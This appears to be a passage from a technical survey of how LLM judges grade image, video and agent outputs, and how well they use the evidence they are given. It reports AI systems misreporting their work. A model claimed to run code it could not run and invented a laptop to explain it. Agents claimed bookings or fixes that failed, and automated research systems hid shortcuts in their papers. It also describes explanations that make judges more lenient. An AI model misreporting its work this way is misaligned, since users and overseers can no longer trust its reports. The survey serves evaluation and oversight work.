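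For video, a judge often gets a selection of still frames with the soundtrack or a transcript. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested how well this works on video collections of about 100 hours. Each judge saw 128 frames and chose the better of two answers to a question. Spread evenly over 100 hours, 128 frames are one frame every 47 minutes, so a judge could easily miss the scene that mattered. The paper therefore also tested frames from the 64 half-minute clips that best matched the question.

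The best judge was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People agreed with the intended answer 93.0% of the time on a sample of 152 pairs. Searching for relevant clips raised accuracy by up to 10.5 points, but even the best search method found the right parts of the video only 37.9% of the time. Sharper frames and longer reasoning barely helped. The main problem seems to have been that the judges didn't have the right frames.

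Islam and Song tried to prevent anyone from choosing the better answer using only the transcript. A model took a correct answer and changed only visible details, such as a colour, a gesture or an on-screen graphic, to produce four increasingly wrong answers. Two other models tried to rank all five answers from the text alone, and Islam and Song discarded the set if both succeeded. They also required another model, given the video, to rank the four wrong answers correctly.

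Despite this, judges lost only 2 to 7 points when they had just the frames or just the transcript. One possible reason is that the text check was too lenient. A set passed even if one of the two models ranked it perfectly, and choosing between two answers is easier than ranking five. Another possible reason is that the frames missed the relevant scene so often that losing them made little difference.

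### Writing a description and testing what it leaves out

A team can test its own descriptions in the same way, by changing only visible details. Suppose a text-only judge will grade what models write about a photograph of an orchestra rehearsal. Someone looks at the photograph and writes: "A director stands on a low platform, facing about twenty seated musicians. The nearest violinist sits two metres to his left." The team then writes pairs of statements about the photograph, one true and one false.

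| True | False | Does the description settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The violinist can't reach the director from her seat | The violinist can reach the director from her seat | Yes |
| There are three cellos | There are four cellos | No |
| The director is wearing glasses | The director is not wearing glasses | No |
| One musician is looking at a phone | Every musician is watching the director | No |

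The judge grades every statement twice, once with the description and once without it. If it can tell the statements in a pair apart without the description, it is relying on the wording or on general knowledge, so that pair is no use for this test. When the description doesn't help the judge tell them apart either, the team can add the missing detail or stop scoring claims of that kind. The true statements also show whether the judge treats everything the description omits as made up. Letting the judge answer "the description does not settle this" should reduce that problem, and the share of such answers shows how much of the output it can't check.

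The false statements should resemble mistakes that models make. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 21% the model had missed the decisive clue, and in 20% it had misidentified an object, a person or someone's role. In 12% it had misread which way something faced, and in 12% it had misjudged size or distance. These proportions are rough, because Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes from the question, the reference and the wrong answer, without seeing the scene. But they suggest that a description should give positions, directions and distances as well as name what is there.

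The rest of the description depends on what the judge has to decide. For a single question, it should contain the facts that establish the answer and those that rule out likely wrong ones. For open-ended outputs, it should list people, objects, counts and any readable text, and indicate where the list is complete. The judge can reject an answer that mentions a harp if the description reads "There are three cellos and no other large instruments", but not if it reads only "There are three cellos". The description should also note what is unclear or hidden, so that the judge can recognise answers that include details the model could not have made out. Descriptions of recordings need times, because a model can name the right events in the wrong order.

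Whoever writes the description should do so before reading any of the outputs. If a model writes it, it should be a different model from the one under test, which could make the same mistakes in the description as in its answers. The team can then have the judge regrade a sample of outputs with the original image or recording in place of the description, and see which verdicts change. A person who has seen or heard the original should settle those cases, because some judges largely ignore an image even when they have it.

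## Grading agents that use tools

An agent that issues refunds or books flights changes things outside the conversation, so its final message is only part of what needs grading. A judge may also need to know what actions the agent took and what changed as a result.

### Four views of one refund

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund a pair of headphones that cost €200. The shop keeps a 10% restocking fee, so the correct refund is €180. The shop's agent must confirm who the customer is, look up the order, read the refund policy, check that the order is eligible, pay the refund and reply. It replies, "I've refunded €180 to your card." A judge could have any of four views of this work:

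- The *final reply*, together with the customer's request.
- The *end state*, meaning what the shop's systems contain once the agent has finished. Usually a program compares this with the state that a correct run would leave.
- The *full trajectory*, which is the record of every tool call, its result and the reply.
- *Live access*, which means that the judge has the trajectory and can also query the shop's systems.

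| What went wrong | Final reply | End state | Full trajectory | Live access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never paid the refund | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| The agent paid €200 | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| The agent skipped the eligibility check, but the order was eligible | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| The reply also promises a €10 voucher that nobody issued | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
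| The payment tool reported success, but the payment failed | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Visible |

"Visible" means only that the judge's view contains the evidence, and the judge can still overlook it. A judge with live access sees the system's current state, which may have changed since the agent acted. If an employee corrects a wrong refund before the judge looks, the payment system will show the right amount.

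τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, grades the end state. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, explain that it compares the final database with a known goal and checks whether the agent told the customer anything they needed to know, such as a price. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, grade the trajectory instead. They turn each task into a checklist with items such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and a judge marks each item from the log. This saves writing a separate checking program for every kind of task, but the judge can't discover that a tool wrongly reported success.

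### The same model with and without the steps

Mohammadi's trajectory-judge study, which supplied the measure of paired discrimination, compares grading from the final reply with grading from the full trajectory. It uses a simulated refund desk much like this one. A script plays the agent and handles every case correctly. A program then makes one change to a correct run and replays it, so every faulty run has a matching good one. The refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, so a run can break the procedure and still reach the right result.

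The judges graded 400 runs: 100 good ones and 50 with each of six faults. Two of the judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The reply judge saw only the request and the reply, and was told not to flag a run just because it couldn't see the steps. The step judge saw the full trajectory and had to check each step against the written procedure.

| Fault | Does it change the reply? | Reply judge's recall | Step judge's recall |
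|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order twice and never reads the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |

The reply judge also flagged 33 of the 100 good runs, and the step judge flagged none.

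The reply judge's paired discrimination was zero on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. Its recall on them varied because it flagged some kinds of reply more often than others, even when the run was good. It flagged 13 of 17 good runs that ended in a full refund, but none of 50 good runs that escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. Its recall was therefore high on a fault that can occur only when a refund is due.

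Mohammadi later ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software. The reply judge's recall on those four faults fell to between 20% and 26%. A team tracking recall would have concluded that its judge had gotten worse, although the judge had never been able to detect these faults.

The step judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, and what it caught depended on the wording. It flagged a promised €10 voucher all eight times but the other three promises only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply included a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which was not mentioned anywhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found that they followed the procedure and passed the run with 92% confidence. In at least 11 of the misses, the judge repeated the invented promise in its explanation and accepted it.

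These two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they saw, so Mohammadi also tested the other combinations. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply reached a paired discrimination of 0.69 on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, compared with 1.00 for one told to check each step. The judge told to assess only the reply caught every skipped eligibility check and every wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy. So the judge had to see the steps to catch any of these faults, and had to be told to check them to catch the less obvious ones reliably.

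Running the step judge three times and taking the majority verdict brought no measurable gain, mainly because the judge tended to miss the same promises each time. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every good one.

### What the step judge's flags would be worth in use

Three-quarters of the runs in this test were faulty, far more than a working refund desk should produce. Suppose instead that 500 of 10,000 runs (5%) are faulty and that the six faults are equally common.

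| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply judge | 307 | 3,135 | 9% |
| Step judge with no false alarms | 428 | 0 | 100% |
| Step judge with a false-alarm rate of 3.62% | 428 | 344 | 55% |

The last row is included because 100 good runs are too few to establish that a judge never raises false alarms. The 95% interval for the step judge's false-alarm rate extends to 3.62%, and at that rate nearly half of its flags would be wrong. If it had raised no false alarms in 1,000 good runs, the upper limit would be about 0.37% and the worst-case precision about 92%. A team that plans to act on every flag should therefore devote much of its testing to good runs.

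The recall in this calculation is also uncertain, because real agents make different mistakes from the planted ones. Mohammadi let the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 cases itself, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13, all of them cases where the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same session. In the planted cases the agent said it was looking into the matter, while in the seven cases the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution.

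These are small numbers from one simulated desk, and both models are small enough to run on a single workstation. Stronger judges may well do better on invented promises and early stops. But any judge that sees only the request and the reply will also score zero on faults that leave the reply unchanged.

False alarms are also more common on less tidy runs. Pisupati and colleagues had three experts review 1,131 steps that LLM judges had flagged in τ-bench and coding runs by model-driven agents. The experts rejected 287 of the flags (25%). For another 289, the judge had found the right step but explained the error badly. With low reasoning effort, 41% of the flags from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, were wrong, compared with 16% with high effort. The judges had instructions to flag inefficient steps as well as harmful ones, which probably increased the number of disputed flags. The experts reviewed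 only flagged steps, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed.

### Claims of work the agent never did

Some agents report actions they never took. In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which found that this OpenAI model often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. When users questioned the claim, the model sometimes said it had used a laptop outside the chat. A judge with the record of tool calls can spot such a claim immediately, because the record contains no call that ran code. A judge with only the answer might be able to check the result, but not whether code produced it.

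A false report can also lead to further actions. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent said that a flight booking had gone through, although it hadn't taken the page snapshot that would have shown the result. It then created two real calendar events with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed". An end-state check that looked only at the calendar would have found what the user expected. The study's judge generally caught agents that claimed success without completing the task, because it compared their tool calls with specific criteria.

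The problem also occurs outside office software. *From Language to Action* (2026) had models control a simulated robot and compared what they believed they had achieved with the actual state of the simulation. Claude succeeded in every trial. All the other models sometimes believed they had succeeded when they had failed, and DeepSeek V3.1 believed it had succeeded every time.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often customer service agents falsely claim to have completed a task. It covers 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by agents from eight model families. In 1,730 of these runs, the agent left the database in the wrong state. Advani counted a failed run as a *false success* if the agent's closing message claimed completion and did not admit a problem. Of the failures, 616 (36%) were false successes, and the rate ranged from 13% for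 GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

False successes made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This might be a good reason to let customers confirm that a problem is fixed. But telecom was the only such domain, so something else about those tasks could explain the difference.

LLM judges were poor at recognising false successes even with the full trajectory. Advani scored them by AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Chance is 0.5, and the best result across all five judges and all prompts was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. With the message included, it scored 0.576. Telling the judge exactly what the task required gave 0.632, so not knowing the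 requirements doesn't fully explain its poor performance.

Confident endings seem to contribute to the judges' errors. When Advani compared false successes with runs in which the agent admitted failure, the judges were much more likely to treat the honest runs as failures. The AUROCs were 0.18 to 0.30, whereas a judge that recognised both groups as failures would score about 0.5.

Advani also cites near-chance scores on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, as evidence that judges fail, but every run in that test was a failure, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5. The τ²-bench labels combine the wording of the closing message with the final state of the database, so they may include agents that made the wrong change and described it truthfully. For example, an agent that wrongly pays €200 and says so has made an error but hasn't invented anything. All five judges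 are at least a year old, so current models might do better.

Advani's alternative is a small text classifier trained on runs with known outcomes. If a team reviewed the 10% of runs that each method ranked as most suspicious, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge would find 13%. Half of the runs the classifier selected would be false alarms. The classifier also relies on the vocabulary of its domain. Its AUROC dropped from 0.83 on new tasks to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. It doesn't verify what happened, so its proper use is to choose which runs someone should check.

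### Right result, wrong procedure

An end-state check catches many false claims, but it passes runs that reached the right result by breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), cited by Advani, found that 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successful had violated the procedure, for example by bypassing a required policy check. In Mohammadi's test set, 175 of the 300 faulty runs ended with the correct refund or escalation, so a program that checked only this outcome would pass all 175.

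Whether the skipped eligibility check matters depends on why a team is grading. If the headphones were eligible for a refund, skipping the check did not harm this customer, but the same agent would also refund a customer whose order was not eligible.

End-state checks can also reject good work. Pisupati and colleagues describe a coding task that called for summary statistics without specifying how to round them. The agent rounded correct prices to two decimal places, but the benchmark required all the digits and marked the answer wrong. Before relying on such a check, a team should try it on several correct runs that differ in format and order of steps.

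### Auditing automated research

Some AI systems plan experiments, write and run the code, and write a paper about the results. A reviewer who sees only the paper is in much the same position as a judge who sees only an agent's reply. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes, so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

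In one experiment, researchers deliberately mislabeled 30% of the test examples, so an honest method should have reached about 70% accuracy at most. One of Agent Laboratory's papers reported 71%. Its code showed that the system had evaluated the method on only a subset of the data. In another run, the system had created its own dataset to save time. Neither paper disclosed these shortcuts, so a reader could not distinguish them from papers that used the full data.

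Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems choose which results to report. They gave each system's selection mechanism five candidate studies and then reversed the test scores, so that the candidates with the best training and validation results had the worst test results. Both mechanisms favoured high test scores even when the other results were weak. This is a serious flaw because a system that tries many methods and reports the one with the best test score will overstate how well that method works. But its paper can look the same as one from a team that tried a single method.

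Finally, they had an LLM auditor decide whether the research was flawed. Given only the paper, the auditor had an accuracy of 51%, close to guessing on an evenly split set, and an F1 of 0.48. Given the logs and code as well, it reached 74% and 0.75. The logs were most useful for detecting biased choices of benchmark, metric or result, and the code for detecting incorrect implementations.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated papers, and these results seem to justify that recommendation well. But the auditor was still wrong about a quarter of the time, and the study covered only two systems and one artificial task. Logs make an audit possible, but passing an audit by this method would be weak evidence that a paper is sound.

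### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge with live access can look for evidence that is missing from the trajectory. You et al. describe the process as a loop in which the judge chooses a check, runs it, adds the result to its evidence, and then chooses another check or gives a verdict. Some judges follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose each check based on what they have found so far. On the refund desk, a judge with live access could search the payment system for the €180 and find that the payment had failed.

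In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges with tools do better than judges that only read the record of the agent's run. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office documents. For all tasks except searches, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge could inspect with tools. For searches, the judge could open web pages. In one search task, the agent had to find films released on the same day in the United States and China, and the judge opened the cited pages to confirm the dates for *The Beekeeper*.

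| Judge | F1 from the record alone | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not in the full test |

Tools added about 13 points for both models, with the largest gains on presentations. But GPT-5 mini with tools still scored below Gemini 3 Pro without them, so the paper's claim that its tool-using judges consistently beat the best judges without tools is too strong. A team might do about as well by switching to a stronger model as by adding tools.

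F1 is also a generous measure here, because successful runs count as the positive cases. The published error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would score about 62. That is higher than either GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek V3.2 scored on those runs without tools. Even with tools, DeepSeek V3.2 passed 49% of the failed file runs and 57% of the failed database runs. These pass rates matter more than the overall score to a team that wants to stop bad runs from getting through.

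Tools sometimes made the verdicts worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on the file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 with tools. On one set of searches, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 60.8 to 65.9 with tools in one agent framework but fell to 51.1 in another. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared judges with tools on benchmarks that are mostly about people's preferences.

Most errors happened after the judge had its evidence. Shi and colleagues attribute about 56% of DeepSeek V3.2's errors on file tasks to misreading what a tool returned and 37% to faulty reasoning from correct evidence. Missing or badly chosen tool calls accounted for about 7%. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found all seven pairs of duplicates and noted the correct reading of the instruction, but it passed the run because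 it considered the agent's interpretation "defensible".

In another case, the judge looked for a file the agent should have created, found that it did not exist and wrote that the agent had failed, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of budget before giving its final verdict or that the software read the wrong part of the judge's output. A team can catch errors like this by checking that each verdict matches the reasoning before it.

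These judges also cost more. Shi and colleagues give no price per verdict, but their budget limited the full test with tools to two models, and every office-document run needed its own cloud machine. Allowing more rounds of tool use improved the verdicts, with most of the gain from the first few rounds. Raising reasoning effort helped less consistently. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Shi and colleagues shortened web pages by having the judge's own model summarise them first, so on search tasks the judge could still miss a fact that the summary left out.

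### Checks for the refund desk

A program can do most of the checking for a routine refund without a model. It can confirm that the payment went through, that the amount matches the authorised €180, and that the log shows an eligibility check before the payment. These checks cover every failure in the headphones example except the invented voucher.

Such rules should cover only what the procedure requires. Mohammadi tried a rule that demanded the exact sequence of steps in the script. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 model-driven runs that the other rules had passed. The agent escalated the case more than once in 25 of those 27 and escalated it without an eligibility check in 17, and some runs had both problems.

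To catch the voucher, the team can give a judge the reply and the tool results, and ask it to name the result that supports each claim. Mohammadi didn't test a separate check like this, so the team should first try it on replies with planted promises in varied wording. It is best to use a judge with live access only for disputed cases and a random sample of the rest, where it may find problems that no rule covers. That judge should have read-only access or work on a copy of the data, so it can't change the refund it is checking.

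## Judges that are given the evidence but do not use it

A judge can receive a photograph and still decide from the text alone, just as some judges gained almost nothing from seeing a long document in full. Images make the problem easy to study because a researcher can remove the image, keep the text unchanged and run the judge again.

### What removing the image costs

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, ran this test on six models that can read images. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a question about an image. Its accuracy was the share of its choices that matched people's.

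The *image reliance score* is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. On answer pairs from Chen and colleagues' MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right 66.45% of the time with the image and 65.46% without it, so its score was 0.99 points. None of the six judges gained as much as 3 points on these pairs, and two did slightly worse with the image. On VL-RewardBench, a set of pairs chosen because smaller models got them wrong, the largest gain was 4.02 points.

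A judge that studies the image can still get a low score if the better answer is usually obvious from the text, because the image then adds little. But these judges were wrong on about a third of the pairs or more, so they had plenty of room to improve.

### A preference for the fuller answer

Zou and colleagues describe a judge comparing two answers to a question about the name of a park in an image. The first answer correctly said that the image didn't show the name. The second gave an invented name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image didn't show a name. They give more examples like this but don't report how often it happens overall.

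They do measure how strongly judges favour the more informative answer (the more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed one). To label the pairs, GPT-4o picked the more informative answer in each without seeing the image, and people agreed with its picks more than 90% of the time. *Informativeness bias* is a judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. As a judge, GPT-4o had accuracies of 85.3% and 26.3%, a bias of 59.0 points. A coin toss would have been right on half of the second group, so GPT-4o was usually choosing the answer that people had rejected.

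This is hard to see in GPT-4o's overall accuracy of about 66% (0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3) because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs. If the two groups were the same size, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 56%.

Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length explains only part of the bias. When Zou and colleagues made the two answers nearly equal in length, GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points. The measure treats any preference for the less informative answer as a preference for the correct one, but people may simply dislike padding. Zou and colleagues also changed human labels they considered wrong before running the tests, so the standard partly reflects their judgment.

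### Correcting the answers before comparing them

The proposed fix, BIRCH, has the judge first check both answers against the image, remove or rewrite whatever the image doesn't support, and merge the results into one corrected answer. The judge then compares the original answers with the corrected one. In one example, "Boeing 747" became "a commercial airliner", with a note that the image doesn't confirm the exact model.

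BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight judges and both benchmarks. The largest gains were mostly among the stronger models. It roughly doubled the running time of the one model that Zou and colleagues timed.

The corrected text works because it covers the details in both answers. When GPT-4o wrote its own answer from scratch and used that as the reference, its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1%. It became better at rejecting false details but also rejected true ones that its own answer had left out, much like the judge that compared news summaries with a reference summary.

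BIRCH doesn't remove the bias. On pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance. The judge can also carry a mistake into its corrected text, as when it kept a figure of 5.2 million that should have been 5,200 million.

### Reward models that learn shortcuts from text

Judges can learn during training not to use the evidence they are given. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models on each of three public datasets of preferred and rejected answers about images. On new pairs from the dataset a model was trained on, accuracy averaged 91.4%, and removing the images during testing lowered it by only 2.8 points. On pairs from the other two datasets, accuracy with the images was just 68.1%.

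This can happen with POVID, one of the datasets, because its rejected answers are good answers with false details added. A reward model can therefore learn to treat unrequested details as a sign of a bad answer, without checking any image. The model trained on POVID was right on 100% of new POVID pairs but only 47.8% of the pairs in one of the other datasets. GPT-4o took the opposite shortcut, treating extra detail as a sign of quality.

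To find out how much the reward models depended on text, Li and colleagues trained a second set of models without images. On unfamiliar datasets, the ordinary reward models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on pairs that the text-only models got wrong than on pairs that the text-only models got right. A gap this large suggests that the ordinary models relied on text, although some of it would exist anyway because a confusing or mislabelled pair is hard for both kinds of model.

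They then used the text-only model to improve training. Each example's weight was the text-only model's loss, a measure of how wrong it was, divided by the sum of both models' losses. If the text-only model had a loss of 1.5 and the ordinary one 0.5, the example got a weight of 0.75. If the losses were 0.1 and 0.3, the weight was 0.25. Training therefore concentrated on examples that couldn't be judged from the text alone. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell by 1.2 points on familiar ones.

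### Explanations that make judges more lenient

An explanation attached to an answer can also draw a judge away from the image. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, built a benchmark called JUPE to measure this. It keeps the image, the question and the answer the same and changes only the explanation. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent things. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 96 of them wrong and 84 right. Fourteen judges then decided whether each answer was correct, with these average results:

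| Explanation attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 19.1 points |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 17.1 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 16.9 points |
| Argument written to persuade | 29.9% | 12.6% | 17.3 points |
| Generic text with no specific content | 45.5% | 25.1% | 20.4 points |
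| Reasoning from a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 20.5 points |

The judges became about 13 points less likely to reject a wrong answer when it came with a plausible explanation. Arguments using 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats, worked no better than a plain justification. Generic text had little effect, so the judges were responding to support for the particular answer, not just to the presence of an explanation.

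Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more right answers. A team that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the change.

Suppose a judge gives each answer a private score for how likely it is to be right and accepts every answer above some threshold. If the threshold drops, the judge accepts more right answers and more wrong ones, but it can still rank answers as well as before. If the judge gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, their scores move closer together, and no threshold separates them as well as before.

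Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures the two separately. It converts each rejection rate into a position on a normal curve, *z*, and defines discrimination as

*d*′ = *z*(wrong answers rejected) − *z*(right answers rejected).

The average rates in the table give a *d*′ of 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with a plain one. The threshold, which is the mean of the two *z* values, drops from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and also found a clear shift towards leniency but no clear change in average discrimination.

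A lenient threshold is easier to fix than poor discrimination, but the fixes tested so far have only partly worked. In a test of ten judges given persuasive explanations, telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 24.4% to 30.4%, still below the 40.2% they rejected without an explanation. The instruction helped Gemma 3-12B a great deal but made InternVL3.5-8B slightly worse. Warning the judges that the explanation might bias them had almost no effect.

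The shift matters most when a team compares a system that explains its answers with one that doesn't. The judge would probably favour the first even if both were wrong equally often. Grading the answers first with the explanations removed would avoid this.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when a plausible explanation was attached, while the open models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer. All the judges ran with little or no reasoning, and on average they answered only 52% of the questions correctly on their own. But on a set of easier questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

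### Evidence that judges do read the image

Cai and colleagues also ran 11 of the judges with a blank image. When the answers came without explanations, the two rejection rates differed by 16.7 points with the real image and 5.6 points with the blank one, so the image did help the judges tell right answers from wrong ones. It also helped when the answers came with explanations.

GPT-5.4 mini shows why a team needs both rates. With a blank image, it rejected 58.3% of wrong answers, up from 17.7%, but it also rejected 57.1% of right answers, up from 7.1%. The first rate alone would look like a big improvement, even though the judge had almost stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

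In both this study and Zou and colleagues', the image helped the judges a little, but they were still unreliable. The image raised the JUPE judges' balanced accuracy from about 0.53 to 0.58, a gain of roughly 5.5 points, while Zou and colleagues' judges gained up to 4 points in plain accuracy. The findings seem to contradict each other because the two studies report them on different scales.

The tasks also differed. Judges could settle many of Zou and colleagues' pairs from the text alone, because people usually preferred the more informative answer. The image helped the judges more when people preferred the less informative one.

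### A low grounding score does not prove that a judge ignores the image

Researchers can also test a judge by editing the image so that a false statement becomes true. For example, if an answer gives a bar's height as 40 and the chart shows 60, they can redraw the bar at 40. A judge that uses the chart should then change its verdict. The *grounding score* is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit, minus the share that change when researchers save the image in a different form with the same content, so a judge that ignores the image scores 0.

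In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) argue that this grounding score can make a judge look worse than it is. They compared the score with a simpler test, in which the judge is given the original image and scores a correct line of reasoning and a copy with one planted visual error. If the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that ignores the image will score the correct one higher at most half the time.

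Nine judges were tested on four datasets, and in six of the 36 combinations, the grounding score was below 0.20 but the judge caught more than half of the planted errors. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-Vision on questions about a map of US states. Its grounding score was 0.00, yet it caught the planted error in all 22 examples. Anyone who relied on the grounding score alone would have concluded that the model wasn't reading the map.

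That case is real but not typical of the judge. Llama-3.2-Vision's average detection rate over the four datasets was 0.48, so it averaged only about 0.31 on the other three. Its score of 0.00 on the maps was also partly due to the scoring method, which counted a change in the judge's rating only if it flipped the verdict. The count of six false alarms is also approximate, because Khanbayov and Kurban give no margins of error for the detection rates.

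Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that a judge's verdict may not reflect an edit because the judge didn't notice it, or because the judge noticed it but gave more weight to what it expected to see. If the main problem were that judges didn't notice the edits, larger edits should work better. They tested this by varying how much they changed the bars in charts, and for three of the four judges larger changes made no clear difference.

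On the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read. This fits the results from JUPE and Zou and colleagues, because a judge can use an image for some decisions and not for others. It may spot a planted error when two texts are otherwise the same, but accept a false answer because it is more detailed or comes with a good explanation.

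A judge that passes either test may still judge badly. When the judges chose the best of several answers about charts, they picked a visually wrong one 11% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. Neither the grounding score nor the detection rate reliably predicted which judges would do this most.

### Verdicts that change for no good reason

A changed verdict doesn't prove that a judge used the image's content either. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, had 13 models label how literal or figurative phrases were in 200 sentences. One sentence, for example, said that a man kicked the bucket after a long illness. The models labelled each sentence without an image, with an image of the meaning it used, and with an image of the opposite meaning. They were told to ignore the images.

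Adding an image that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Agreement with human annotators stayed at about 54% with either kind of image or none. When the two images produced different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of what the images showed, so adding an image changed labels without shifting them towards its meaning.

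This was a labelling task, so the percentages may not apply to judges of AI outputs. But the same thing could happen with an image reliance score, which subtracts one average from another. A score near zero could mean that the image changed no verdicts, or that it changed many and the gains and losses cancelled out. A team that acts on individual verdicts should therefore count the changed verdicts as well as comparing the averages.

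### Blanking, swapping and planting errors

A team can check for these problems with about 50 pairs of similar photographs. In the orchestra example, one photograph might show three cellos and the other four. The team writes two short, equally informative answers for each pair, such as "There are three cellos" and "There are four cellos", so that each answer is right for only one photograph. The judge first grades each answer twice with each photograph, so that the team knows how often its verdicts change on identical inputs.

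| Test | What a good result shows | What a bad result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the photograph with a blank image | The judge separates right from wrong answers less well, so the photograph was helping | If nothing changes, the judge may be ignoring the photograph or unable to read it |
| Swap in the other photograph of the pair | The verdicts reverse, so the judge is using the detail that differs | If the verdicts stay the same, the judge may have missed this detail but used others |
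| Show one photograph with the right answer and a copy containing a planted error | The judge prefers the right answer, so it can read that detail | If it doesn't, the detail may be too hard to see or the judge may have rated both answers equally |

In the blank test, the team should compare the rejection rates for right and wrong answers, not just count changed verdicts. The four commercial judges that Khanbayov and Kurban tested changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but 57% when it was an unrelated picture, so they were reacting partly to the absence of an image. If a judge can still tell right answers from wrong ones when the image is blank, it is getting a clue from elsewhere in its prompt.

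In the planted-error test, a judge that guessed would prefer the right answer in at least 32 of 50 pairs only about 3% of the time. A score that high is good evidence that the judge can read the detail, as long as it can't score as well with a blank image. If the judge passes this test but fails the swap test, the team should check whether the swap changed its ratings but not its verdict.

If the judge fails all three tests, the team can ask it directly how many cellos there are. If it gets the number wrong, it probably can't read the photograph well enough, so the team needs a better judge or a written description of the photograph. If it gets the number right, it can see the cellos but isn't using what it sees when it grades. The team can then try having it correct the answers it is grading before it compares them.

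If a judge passes the planted-error test, the team should repeat it on outputs like those the judge will grade in practice. The team can make some of the wrong answers more detailed than the right ones and attach plausible explanations to others. If the judge catches the error in the short answer but misses it in the longer version, the team should have it check the factual claims before it sees the rest of the output.

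## Debate before a judge who cannot read the evidence

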